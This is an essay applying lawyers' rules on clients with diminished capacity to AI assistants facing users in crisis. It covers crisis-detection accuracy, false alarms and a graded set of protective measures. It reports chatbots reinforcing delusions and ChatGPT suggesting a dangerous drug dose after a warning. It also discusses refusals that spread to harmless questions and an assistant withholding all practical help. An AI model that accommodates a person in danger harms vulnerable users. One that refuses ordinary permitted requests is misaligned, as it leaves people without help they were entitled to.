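Paragraph (b) protects clients, while Comments 19 and 20 deal with people who are too ill or confused to become clients. The North Carolina State Bar's *Proposed Rule 1.14 Client with Decision-Making Limitations* prints both comments in full. The State Bar of Michigan's proposal repeats Comment 18 where the first half of Comment 19 should be.

Suppose a neighbor brings a woman with advanced dementia to a lawyer because the county will auction her house tomorrow over unpaid taxes. She cannot hire the lawyer because she can't understand what a lawyer is for. Under Comment 9, the lawyer may still ask a court to postpone the sale if the threatened harm is imminent and irreparable and the lawyer reasonably believes that nobody else is available to represent her. She or someone acting in good faith for her must also have consulted the lawyer, as the neighbor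 has here. The harm requirement is stricter than the one in paragraph (b), which also covers harm that is months away or could be repaired later.

Emergency action may go no further than averting the harm, so the lawyer may seek a postponement but may not look for a buyer for the house. Under Comment 10, the lawyer should keep her confidences as if she were a client, tell the court what their relationship is, and formalize that relationship or find her other protection as soon as possible. Ordinarily the lawyer should not seek payment, which removes the financial motive that the dissent saw in Eugster's case.

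In July 2025 the American Bar Association's working group cut a clause from this Comment because a commenter thought it might encourage lawyers to act for people they had no prior relationship with. The final text has a separate sentence about who must have consulted the lawyer.

An assistant often meets strangers in crisis. Someone might open a new account at two in the morning and type "I can't do this anymore." This person has consulted the assistant, much as someone in an emergency might consult a lawyer, but the message could be about a plan for suicide or trouble with a chemistry degree. The assistant has to ask which before it can judge whether the harm is imminent. Comment 19's limit on emergency action also suits an assistant, which should try to get the person safely through the night without taking charge of their treatment or marriage. Comment 20's duty to regularize the relationship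 has a rough equivalent in bringing in people who can stay involved after the chat ends.

The requirement that nobody else be available works poorly for AI assistants. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.14 Client with Diminished Capacity*, which explains the older wording, permits emergency help only if the lawyer concludes that no one else can act for the person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death. She had a therapist, two parents and a best friend who could in principle have acted for her, but she told none of them. A better test for an assistant is whether anyone who could help knows about the danger, which it can find out by asking.

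### How many users are in danger

The newest known company-wide rates are more than a year old. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in more than one group. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, respectively.

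OpenAI cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably. The estimates also depend on the unit being counted. Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, including implicit ones, appeared in only 0.05% of messages, because even a person in crisis sends many messages about other things.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has data on a broader kind of vulnerability. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for their potential to lead people to false beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions they might regret. They also graded conditions that could make such outcomes more likely. The most common condition was user vulnerability, and about one conversation in 300 showed evidence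 of severe vulnerability. The most common severe danger was that the conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

These figures are not directly comparable, since OpenAI reports the percentage of users in a week and Anthropic reports the percentage of conversations. Neither shows how many users would meet the conditions of Rule 1.14. A recently bereaved man, for example, may be severely vulnerable but still managing with his brother's help. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

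They also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms. The romance swindler's victim in the Maryland example was presumably satisfied too, so a provider can't assume that a satisfied user is safe.

### How well AI recognizes a crisis

An assistant's own ability to recognize a crisis varies widely between models. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation and edited a checklist for it. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognizing the crisis, the best met 93.3%, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it still left out at least one step for getting help that the clinicians had asked for, though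 most of those replies offered some route to a human. Every conversation involved a person in distress, so the test could not measure how often models see a crisis where there is none.

Newer models do better when the crisis is obvious. In August 2026 Transluce, an organization that tests AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining failures often involved ambiguous requests. For example, recent models would still help write a story when its details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide.

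A request may look innocent without the context of what the user wrote last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests, the summaries raised the rate of safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the risk was spread over several conversations. OpenAI also wanted to avoid overreacting in ordinary chats. It found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, but it did not report a false-alarm rate.

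Judging a detector requires both its sensitivity, the share of people in danger whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe people whom it does not flag. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, report both for a system with two automated stages. A small, fast model reads each message along with the conversation so far. If it flags possible danger, a second model reasons about whether the danger is real, to filter out metaphors, exaggeration and memories of past crises.

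On simulated conversations, this system had 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity. On writing by real people, its sensitivity was 88%, and its specificity was 94% for Reddit posts and 98% for single prompts. The team works mainly at Sword Health, a digital health company.

Five experienced psychologists labeled the simulated conversations to provide the correct answers. They generally agreed on whether a conversation contained risk, but agreed less on when the risk appeared. When they disagreed about the timing, their answers were about two turns apart on average. If specialists reading a whole transcript can differ by two turns, an assistant that waits for one more message before raising the alarm has not necessarily failed.

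### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are in acute danger, the same percentage as OpenAI's weekly rate for signs of suicidal planning or intent. For illustration, assume the provider's detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and staff then review everyone it flags, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

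| Stage | People in danger | People not in danger | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | |
| Flagged by the detector | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Still flagged after human review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

The detector catches 1,350 of the 1,500 people in danger. It wrongly flags only 1% of the other 998,500, but that is 9,985 people. Reviewers then clear most of the false alarms, but they also wrongly clear 135 people who are in danger. With the 150 the detector missed, that leaves 285 people in danger whom nobody identifies.

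The share of correct flags depends almost entirely on specificity. A detector that missed nobody would raise that share only from 12% to 13%, while a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 57%. At 85%, the specificity Areias and colleagues report for simulated conversations, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. That estimate is probably too low, because even the safe conversations in their test came from accounts of mental health problems, and a detector should wrongly flag fewer conversations about recipes and spreadsheets. Guessing which users are minors is easier in one respect, because minors are not nearly as rare.

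Data from a real product show the same effect. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones an automated judge had flagged, and found signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six and only five of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2%. Even so, barely half of its 11 flags were right. With only six true cases, the sensitivity is very uncertain and could be as low as 54%. About 1% of these conversations contained such signs, far more than we would expect for a general assistant. If the same error rates held in a population where only 0.15% were in danger, about 15% of the flags would be right.

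The calculation for a million users assumes, probably wrongly, that the two stages err independently, so that reviewers are as accurate on flagged conversations as on any others. A conversation that fools the detector, such as a dark short story or a nurse's question about overdoses, may well fool a tired reviewer too. If the reviewers' specificity fell to 80% on these cases, 1,997 false alerts would get past them and only 38% of the remaining flags would be correct. Both stages may also miss people in danger who write guardedly.

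Reviewing every flag would also be expensive. With 800 million weekly users, this detector would flag about nine million people a week. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 38,000 full-time staff.

### What a flag justifies

The rule requires a reasonable belief but sets no probability threshold. One could argue that the detector's flag is enough. Paragraph (b) requires that the client be *at risk* of harm, not certain to suffer it, and a one-in-eight chance that someone is in acute danger tonight is a serious risk.

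But this argument covers only danger, which is one of the three conditions. The flag doesn't show whether the person can make the decision at hand, or has already called a sister who is on her way over. The 12% also describes 11,335 flagged people as a group, whereas a lawyer is supposed to form a belief about one client from what that client says and does. The assistant or a reviewer can do something similar by reading the conversation and asking questions, and the flag is a good reason to ask them. Human review can support a reasonable belief only if the reviewers check all three conditions, since the 71% in the example also measures danger alone.

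How sure the provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Asking flagged people whether they are safe, or showing them a crisis line, would only briefly irritate the 9,985 who are not in danger. Alerting an outsider requires more certainty. If the provider did so on the detector's flag alone, it would expose about seven safe people for every person in danger. After review, it would still expose about two safe people for every five in danger. The provider still can't ignore its flags, because that would abandon the people in danger and might later count against it in a lawsuit.

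Rule 1.14 permits protective action that is "reasonably necessary." The NYSBA Committee on Standards of Attorney Conduct wanted it to permit any "reasonable" action, arguing that a lawyer should not have to establish necessity, especially in an emergency. One member replied that the stricter wording gave clients' autonomy more protection, and the ABA kept it. For a provider working from uncertain flags, the stricter wording would rule out alerting outsiders about all 11,335 people while asking the users first would sort out many of the cases. The looser wording might permit those alerts because lives are at stake.

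Detectors can also estimate degrees of danger. Each simulated user in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had one of four levels of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and separately one of three levels of openness in conversation. This separation makes sense because a person in immediate danger may reveal very little. A provider that graded its flags by level of risk could send the most urgent to reviewers first, but it should not treat a guarded answer as proof that the danger is low.

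Human review should not delay the mildest help, such as a crisis line number. In the example, the reviewers wrongly cleared 135 people in danger, who would never see the number if it required the reviewers' approval. Ash avoids this problem because its conversational model can offer crisis resources without waiting for the separate safety classifier. Stamatis and colleagues found 80 conversations involving suicidal thinking or self-harm that the classifier missed, and the model offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

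## Choosing the least intrusive measure

Once a client meets all three of paragraph (b)'s conditions, the lawyer has to choose a protective action. Comment 12 lists possible measures and the values that should guide the choice, but it doesn't rank the measures. Consulting family members, the first measure listed, can take more control from a client than some of the others, because the family may learn things she wanted to keep private. A pause leaves the client the most control.

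### From a pause to a protective agency

Suppose a man in a manic episode tells his lawyer to sell his share of the family bakery by Friday, for a third of its value. The lawyer could ask the buyer for two more weeks, a measure Comment 5 calls a "reconsideration period". If the client still wants to sell when he is well, he has lost only some time. A pause is useful when the client's condition is likely to improve or when missing facts will soon turn up. It doesn't help when the harm will happen before the pause ends, as with an eviction on Monday.

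Voluntary arrangements come next, such as a durable power of attorney, which lets someone the client has chosen handle her affairs and stays in force if she later loses the ability to manage them. She must understand the document when she signs it, so the lawyer has to suggest it early. Under Comment 7, the lawyer should still take direction from her where feasible, and may help her remove an agent she no longer trusts. The main risk is that a dishonest agent could use the power to empty her bank account.

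Consulting the family can be gentle if the client is in the room. The Lackawanna Bar Association's *The Conundrum of Capacity Part 2* (2024) reprints a Pennsylvania ethics opinion about a woman with serious memory problems. Her brother, who held her power of attorney, asked her lawyer for a copy of her will. He said she didn't understand it but was afraid to visit the lawyer in case her sister found out. The opinion recommended starting with a "benign approach," in which the lawyer would meet confidentially with the woman and her brother, at the office or at her home, and give her written minutes to keep as a reminder. Stronger measures would become more likely if the brother's motives looked suspect. Under today's Comment 5, the lawyer would also spend some time alone with her, since the brother might be the danger.

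Comment 12 also mentions support groups, healthcare professionals and adult-protective agencies, which are public bodies that investigate abuse and neglect of vulnerable adults. Calling an agency is the strongest measure on the list because neither the client nor the lawyer controls what the agency does next.

In choosing among these measures, the lawyer should consider the client's known wishes and values and her best interests, and should try to intrude as little as possible on her decisions, make the most of her abilities and respect her family and social ties. These aims can conflict. If a woman has hidden her money from her brother for forty years, respect for family ties might suggest phoning him, but her wishes count heavily against it. Comment 5 ranks neither the aims nor the measures. It refers to measures "deemed necessary", which sounds looser than the rule's "reasonably necessary".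 But the rule's text carries more weight, and a drastic step is hard to call reasonably necessary when a milder one would remove the danger.

### Why guardianship comes last

Comment 12's list does not include guardianship, which Comment 15 covers separately. A lawyer may consider guardianship only if the client meets paragraph (b)'s conditions and it is necessary to protect the client's interests. Comment 15 gives the example of a client with substantial property to sell, where the sale may need the signature of someone with legal authority. Even then, the appointment can be temporary or limited, or a court order may be enough instead.

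According to the Comment, this caution is needed because guardianship may be more intrusive, expensive or traumatic than the circumstances require. Mrs. Stead spent $13,500 fighting off a guardian she didn't need. The State Bar of Michigan's printed text also contains a warning that a petition discloses confidential facts, and that the resulting harm may be irreparable even if the court decides against a guardian. A client can also revoke a power of attorney or change her mind after a pause, but she usually has to go back to court to end a guardianship.

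ABA Formal Opinion 96-404 already treated guardianship as a last resort in 1996, according to a summary by Spahn (2000), a lawyer at McGuireWoods. It let a lawyer petition for a guardian for a client but not represent someone else who was seeking one, so a mother's lawyer could not represent her son in petitioning for her guardianship. An ethics opinion from the New York State Bar Association likewise reserves guardianship for cases where "no other protective action" will protect the client's interests.

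Other bar committees were more willing to recommend guardianship. In the South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 94-35*, a lawyer asked whether to drop a client, and how to get the client to help with a claim and make a prudent decision about it. The opinion's summary concluded that the lawyer might be permitted to withdraw and should seek a guardian, and it mentioned no milder step to try first.

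### When a lawyer may leave

A lawyer who takes protective action does not automatically have to stop representing the client. Under Comment 17, the lawyer should consider whether withdrawal has become necessary, for example because of a conflict of interest. A lawyer probably has a conflict if they report a client's son to a protective agency while also handling the son's divorce.

Rule 1.16, the general rule on ending a representation, gives several grounds for voluntary withdrawal. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.16. Declining or terminating representation* uses the ABA's wording. A lawyer may withdraw if doing so has no "material adverse effect" on the client. A lawyer may also withdraw because the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant, even if withdrawing harms the client. For clients who had become incompetent, Opinion 96-404 permitted withdrawal only if it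 would not prejudice them. This stricter view makes sense because a client with severe memory loss, unlike most clients, may not remember that she needs to look for another lawyer.

According to the ABA Journal's *When are lawyers barred from dropping clients because of 'materially adverse' effect?*, ABA Formal Opinion 516 (2025) treats a lawyer's withdrawal as materially adverse only if it significantly impedes the client's matter, raises its cost or harms the client's chance of achieving its objectives. The client's disappointment doesn't count. A lawyer can reduce the harm by helping to find a successor, briefing them on the case and refunding fees for work the successor will have to repeat.

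This test covers only the legal matter, so it can miss what a vulnerable client loses when the lawyer withdraws. Suppose a lawyer has just completed the sale of a confused man's house and learns that the man plans to give the proceeds to a stranger. Withdrawing now would probably have no material adverse effect on the sale, but the man would lose perhaps the only adviser who had noticed the danger.

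### A ladder for an assistant

An assistant can't ask a court for a guardian, but it has a comparable range of responses. It can carry out the first four in the table on its own. The provider decides whether the assistant may end a conversation, and only the provider can suspend an account.

| Measure | Benefit | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid advice | The user learns of the danger and keeps the decision | It may irritate someone who already knows the risk | She can't put the warning in her own words, or the assistant keeps repeating it |
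| Suggested pause | A mood, a few drinks or a false deadline may pass | A real deadline may pass too | The danger grows, or she returns within the hour in a greater hurry |
| Offer of human help | Someone can stay involved after the chat | The help may be unaffordable, unsafe or unwelcome | She has already tried it, or stops replying after the offer |
| Declining one step | The assistant adds nothing to the danger and she still has someone to talk to | A mistaken refusal obstructs a legitimate choice | She asks for the same thing in pieces, or the refusals spread to harmless questions |
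| Ending the conversation | It stops an exchange that is itself doing harm | She loses help when she may need it most | She starts again in a new chat, without the earlier context |
| Suspending the account | It stops repeated misuse | She loses her records and every harmless use as well | She opens another account, or her appeal shows that she was safe |

The first three measures leave the decision with the user and do not require the assistant to judge her capacity. The assistant does not have to try them one at a time, and in an emergency it should offer human help in its first reply. The table leaves out alerts to relatives or the police because they also reveal what the user said. Children may need firmer measures than adults.

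Declining a step purely for the user's own good is a protective action, so all three conditions should be met. California has not adopted Rule 1.14. Lawyers there cannot warn relatives unless the client expressly agrees, so a worried lawyer may be able to do little more than decline the client's instruction, according to JD Supra's *Walking the Razor's Edge*.

An assistant can also decline for a reason unrelated to the user's capacity. Rule 1.16 lets a lawyer withdraw rather than help with something the lawyer considers repugnant, however competent the client is. An assistant could apply the same principle to a single step by refusing to help with a transfer that looks like fraud, whoever asks. It should then give that reason, because a competent user can check whether the transfer is a fraud but will feel insulted if told she is in no state to decide.

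Ending the conversation is the assistant's version of withdrawal, and it can also leave the user worse off. It may be justified when a man has spent nine hours discussing a supposed plot against him, the assistant has tried declining the topic, and he interprets every reply as part of the plot. The provider could still borrow from Rule 1.16, under which a withdrawing lawyer gives reasonable notice and hands over the client's papers. The provider could warn him, let him keep a copy of the chat, tell him where to find a person to talk to, and let him return the next day to discuss something else.

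### Are hotline referrals too blunt?

*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh et al., 2026) criticizes assistants that respond to a person in crisis with a refusal and a standard hotline referral, mainly to limit their developers' liability. A teenager describing her distress for the first time may take this as a rejection and not try again. Some people can't afford the services on offer or have had bad experiences with them.

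One proposal is that assistants act more like teachers, religious leaders and other community helpers who learn to recognize a crisis and connect people with help. The assistant would ask directly about the danger and respond in proportion to it. It would keep talking with the person while making a referral, and look for help they might use. It could rehearse a crisis line call with someone nervous about making one. It would still recommend emergency care when the danger called for it, even if the person objected.

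Kaveladze and colleagues did not test this proposal. Several of them have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. They also suggest legal protection for developers who follow approved guidelines. But their criticism is persuasive within its scope, and it is not really aimed at hotlines. In a survey they cite of American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals. An assistant should therefore offer a hotline number and continue the conversation.

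### Warning people and then helping them anyway

The opposite objection is that assistants fail distressed users by accommodating them. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested this on Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. In the test, a user first writes that the day felt like dying, then that people treat a thirty-year-old as past their prime. The third message asks for something that might win respect, which is a designer bag in one version, a famous partner in another, and weight loss in the last, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Each model received each version 100 times, for 900 sessions in total.

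Lee recorded whether each answer discouraged the idea that the purchase or change would cure the user's unhappiness, and separately whether it helped the user pursue that purchase or change. All three models usually discouraged the idea, at average rates of 93% for Claude, 94% for GPT and 96% for Grok. But GPT also helped in 91% of sessions and Grok in 99%, while Claude never did. Lee calls it "adaptive capitulation" when a model agrees that the world is unfair to the user, then treats this as a reason to supply what it has just discouraged.

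The study's nine hundred sessions repeat three scripts under settings that minimize variation, so they can't show how these models treat distressed people in general. The study involved no real users and did not measure harm. Its scoring also counts practical help as a failure by definition, which seems wrong for the handbag. Once the assistant has asked whether someone who felt like dying is safe, a handbag she can afford poses no substantial danger. A lawyer would give such a client frank advice and then do as she asked. By that standard, GPT did better than Claude in the sessions where it said that a bag would not earn her respect and then described a plain, well-made one. Claude withheld all shopping advice and asked roughly four questions per reply, which is a lot for someone who has had a terrible day.

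Lee acknowledges this drawback, writing that withholding everything presupposes that the user's goal is entirely illegitimate. Lee suggests, but has not tested, a single brief cue that leaves another way of seeing the problem open without contesting the goal. For the version about weight, declining one step would work better than either extreme. The assistant could discuss ordinary meals and exercise and leave the drugs and surgery to a doctor.

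A warning followed by full assistance is much worse when the danger is serious. In May 2025, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, told ChatGPT that he had taken a herbal drug and asked whether a sedative would ease his nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous, then suggested a dose and offered further help. He died within hours, with both drugs and alcohol in his system, and his parents sued OpenAI a year later. The warning may have made things worse by making it seem that the dose allowed for the risk.

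### The pharmacist's answer

American courts have dealt with similar problems in cases about pharmacists. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a dangerous drug when a customer is using it unreasonably faster than prescribed. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacy's computer flagged a drug because of an allergy on the customer's record, but the pharmacist overrode the alert and the customer had a reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn her or her doctor, since a phone call takes little effort. In *Cottam v. CVS* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that undertakes to provide information about a drug must provide complete information.

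A pharmacist who refuses one refill can still answer the customer's questions and fill her other prescriptions. The argument is that AI assistants giving personal advice about drugs should likewise refuse the dangerous part, use what the person has already told them, explain the whole risk and go on helping. In Nelson's case, an assistant doing this would have declined to suggest any dose, told him that his nausea might be a sign that he needed medical attention, given him the number for poison control and kept talking with him.

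An assistant can't see a customer swaying at the counter, as a pharmacist can, so it may need to refuse somewhat earlier. Supporters of the argument also assume that people turn to worse sources when a chatbot refuses to help. This is plausible, but no known published study has followed users after a refusal.

### Savings for a man she has never met

Imagine that Doreen, a 76-year-old widow, asks an assistant to help her send $62,000 of her savings to a man called Martin, whom she met four months ago through a word-game app. She says he works on an oil rig and customs officers won't release his equipment until he pays a fee. She wants a letter telling her bank to make the transfer, and something to say if the staff ask what the money is for.

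Her request fits a common type of fraud. Victims reported losing $929 million to confidence and romance scams in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). People aged 60 and over reported $584 million of such losses, according to HousingWire.

The assistant starts with candid advice. It tells her that an urgent request for money from someone she met online is a typical sign of romance fraud, though it can't know whether Martin is genuine. It asks whether they have met in person and what she would live on if the money never came back. Its next step depends on her answers.

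| What Doreen says | Direction | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Martin has stayed with her twice, and her son knows him well | Down | Mentions any remaining risk and writes the letter |
| He now wants only $200, which she can easily spare | Down | Warns that larger requests may follow and leaves the choice to her |
| Her son must approve large transfers and has refused this one | Down | Explains the likely fraud, but takes no further protective step |
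| They have never met, and he cancels every video call | Up | Suggests waiting until she has checked his story with his employer, using a number she finds herself |
| He wants her to keep it secret and tell the bank she is buying a new roof | Up | Declines to write the letter or the cover story, and offers to help her prepare for a call to the bank's fraud team |
| She has forgotten sending him $9,000 last week, which she mentioned earlier in the chat | Up | Explains more simply, checks what she has understood, and offers to help her call someone she trusts |

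The suggestion to wait can be a strong safeguard. IARDC's *Ethics Inquiry Question of the Month* (2025), a column from the Illinois lawyer regulator, considers a client who has sold a house and wants the lawyer to wire the proceeds to a man the client met online. The column explains that time to reflect is often the most effective safeguard because many such scams rely on false urgency and secrecy. It recommends pausing the transaction, talking to the client in private, warning the client in writing and checking that the client understands. The lawyer may tell the family only if the client appears to lack capacity and faces substantial harm.

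The column also advises delaying the wire until the client has had time to reconsider or someone has independently verified the facts. A delay of a day or two for a serious conversation is part of giving good advice. But if a competent client has heard and understood the warning and repeated the instruction, a lawyer who holds the money for another month is overriding the client without the grounds that paragraph (b) requires.

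Doreen may be competent but deceived. In that case she has no decision-making limitations, and the assistant refuses the letter because writing it would help someone who appears to be a thief. If she keeps forgetting what she has already sent, even with a written list in front of her, she may also meet paragraph (b)'s conditions, and stronger protection becomes easier to justify. An opinion in the Lackawanna Bar Association's collection involves a much clearer case of diminished capacity. A client in a mental health facility had mailed a large check to a girlfriend he had never met, and both the Social Security Administration and a state proceeding had already found him mentally disabled. The opinion allowed his lawyer to seek a guardian, under an older rule that did not require a risk of substantial harm. The lawyer also held the client's power of attorney and hoped to use it to stop the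 check. Under the 2026 Comments, using the power of attorney would be the better first step, because it deals with the immediate danger and leaves the client's other decisions alone.

The Illinois lawyer controls the money, but Doreen's assistant probably does not. If it refuses to write the letter, she can give the bank the instruction herself, so it can protect her mostly by talking with her. An assistant with access to her account could delay the payment, but it should then tell her about the delay and when it will end.

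Closing her account with the assistant would be a mistake, because Martin might then be the only one left advising her. If the account stays open and she sends the money on Tuesday but begins to doubt him on Thursday, the assistant can help her ask the bank to recall the payment.

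## Telling another person

Most of the measures in Comment 12 involve someone besides the lawyer and the client. A lawyer who consults a client's daughter or calls an adult-protective agency has to reveal something about the client, which Rule 1.6 ordinarily forbids without the client's consent. Rule 1.6 covers everything the lawyer learns in the course of the work, including from a neighbor or a bank statement. Paragraph (c) of Rule 1.14 makes an exception for protective action.

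### How much a lawyer may reveal

A lawyer can use this exception to confidentiality only while taking protective action, so all three conditions in paragraph (b) must be met first. Even then, the lawyer may reveal only what they reasonably believe is necessary to protect the client's interests.

*Proposed Changes to Model Rule 1.14* (Sabatino, 2025) follows an imaginary client, Ms. M, who lives alone and is three months behind on her rent. Her lawyer finds that she has the money, pays the arrears, and gets the eviction withdrawn for now. Then the landlord reports that she has twice left a gas burner on until her food burned and set off the smoke alarms. She says she forgot she was cooking. If she meets the conditions for protective action and the lawyer asks a visiting nurse to help, the nurse needs to know about the stove and the forgetting, but not about the rent.

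The ABA used to head this part of the Comments "Disclosure of the Client's Condition". According to the State Bar of Michigan, it changed the heading to emphasize that confidential information may include more than the client's condition. In Ms. M's case, that information also includes her debts.

The older Rule 1.14 justified protective disclosures with the fiction that the client had authorized them. Under Rule 1.6(a), a lawyer may reveal what the client has "impliedly authorized" in order to carry out the work. For example, a client who sues over a car crash has impliedly authorized her lawyer to describe her injuries to the insurer. The older Rule 1.14 treated protective disclosures as authorized in the same way, and a Comment applied this "even when the client directs the lawyer to the contrary". The Nebraska Judicial Branch still prints those words.

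Ms. M's case shows how odd this was. Her lawyer later discovers that her son has been draining her bank account, partly to gamble. She can no longer follow what is happening to her money, but she asks the lawyer not to tell anyone because she doesn't want to get her son in trouble. If the lawyer reports him anyway, it makes little sense to say that she authorized it. Levin, Rusciano and Sabatino (2025) use the same case in their conference slides, *MRPC 1.14*, and put three exclamation marks after the Comment's phrase about contrary directions.

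The 2026 text drops the fiction of implied authorization and says the lawyer "may reveal" the information, and Comment 18 adds that the client's informed consent is not needed. The Syracuse University College of Law lists clearer direction on confidential information as a key change, while Bernabe, who thinks the analysis is essentially the same, leaves it out of his three highlights. The new wording probably allows much the same disclosures as the old. But a lawyer who reports Ms. M's son now has to admit to overriding her, and may think harder about whether the report is necessary.

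The change also makes it clearer that the test is the lawyer's reasonable belief. Suppose a lawyer warns a bank about a confused client's payments to an apparent stranger, who turns out to be the client's physiotherapist. The warning was unnecessary, but the lawyer has not broken paragraph (c) if the evidence at the time made it look necessary. Comment 18 is worded slightly more strictly, since it permits disclosure "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and does not mention belief. Where the two differ, the rule's text prevails.

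### Checking the recipient and telling the client

Before discussing the client with anyone, the lawyer should "at the very least" determine whether that person or organization is likely to act against the client's interests. One reason, according to Comment 18, is that raising doubts about the client's ability to make decisions can lead to proceedings to commit them to a psychiatric hospital.

Ms. M's landlord already knows about the smoke alarms. If the lawyer tells him that her memory is failing, he may try to evict her again, perhaps out of concern for his other tenants. Under the Comment, the lawyer should consider what the recipient will probably do, even if the recipient means well. Eugster believed that Roger Stead meant well and nominated him as his mother's guardian, though she wanted him out of her affairs.

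The lawyer's choice of recipient also depends on what the disclosure is for. Levin and colleagues advise lawyers to take protective action, not "retributive action", and to consider how much the client wants to keep her relationship with her son. One option they offer is to tell the son that the lawyer will report him to adult protective services unless he resigns as his mother's agent. Another is to ask a court to remove him and make him account for the money. Resignation would reveal less to outsiders but would not recover what he has taken.

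Comment 17 also requires the lawyer to inform the client of the protective action, but it doesn't specify when. If the lawyer tells Ms. M before calling the nurse, she can correct a mistake or make the call herself. But telling a client before alerting his bank may be dangerous if he will pass the news on to the swindler, who will hurry him into another payment.

Under Comment 15, a lawyer considering guardianship should discuss the step with the client as far as feasible, unless the client doesn't need the information to make informed choices about the representation and telling her would harm her or make it harder to protect her. Comment 17 contains no such exception, and the Comments don't explain how the two fit together. A sensible reading is that the lawyer may sometimes delay telling the client but must still tell her eventually.

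### When someone may die

Rule 1.6(b)(1) separately allows a lawyer to reveal what they reasonably believe necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". The lawyer doesn't have to find that anyone has trouble making decisions.

Suppose a woman with a terminal illness calmly tells her lawyer that she intends to end her life next week. She understands her illness, her treatment options and what her death would mean to her family. If she has no decision-making limitations, Rule 1.14 gives the lawyer no power to protect her from her own choice, but Rule 1.6(b)(1) still permits the lawyer to tell her husband or her doctor. This is hard paternalism, because it breaks the confidence of someone who may be choosing with full understanding. The lawyer may only disclose her plan, though, and may not make decisions for her.

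The danger must be much clearer than under Rule 1.14. Harm is "reasonably certain" if it is imminent, or if there is a present and substantial threat that it will happen later unless the lawyer acts. A client's remark that his family would be happier without him doesn't meet that standard by itself, but it should lead the lawyer to ask what he means.

| | With consent: Rule 1.6(a) | Protective action: Rule 1.14(c) | Deadly danger: Rule 1.6(b)(1) |
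|---|---|---|---|
| Client's ability | Must be able to give informed consent | Must have decision-making limitations | Irrelevant |
| Danger required | None | Risk of substantial physical, financial or other harm | Reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm |
| Person in danger | Nobody need be | The client | Anyone, including the client |
| Limit on disclosure | What the client agreed to | What seems necessary to protect the client's interests | What seems necessary to prevent the harm |

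No financial loss, however large, satisfies Rule 1.6(b)(1). States have changed this exception too. The University of Georgia School of Law's *Relevant Georgia Rules of Professional Conduct* includes a version that covers some substantial financial losses, but only those "to another". A lawyer whose client is being swindled therefore has to rely on the client's consent or on Rule 1.14.

### Mr. Jones and his son

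In Sabatino's 2023 example, Mr. Jones's lawyer relies on Rule 1.14 to justify telling the son, who is seeking guardianship, about his father's transfers to a romance scammer.

The lawyer has a serious argument for telling someone else. Mr. Jones has lost a lot of money and may lose more. If he can't recognize the swindle even after a patient explanation, he may meet all three conditions for protective action, and consulting family members is the first measure on Comment 12's list. The lawyer also sincerely believes that Mr. Jones needs a guardian, and the judge will have to decide without knowing one of the most important facts.

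Under the 2026 Comments, the lawyer should still keep quiet about the transfers if Mr. Jones opposes the guardianship. The son is the opposing party, though he may love his father, and he will almost certainly use the transfers as evidence. Comment 16 forbids the lawyer to advocate for a guardian whom the client opposes, and secretly giving the other side its best evidence would have the same effect. According to the State Bar of Michigan's report, protective actions that might be proper elsewhere do not apply in litigation over the client's decision-making ability. The report describes such cases in which lawyers have disclosed confidences as "purported protective action", but it doesn't give a number.

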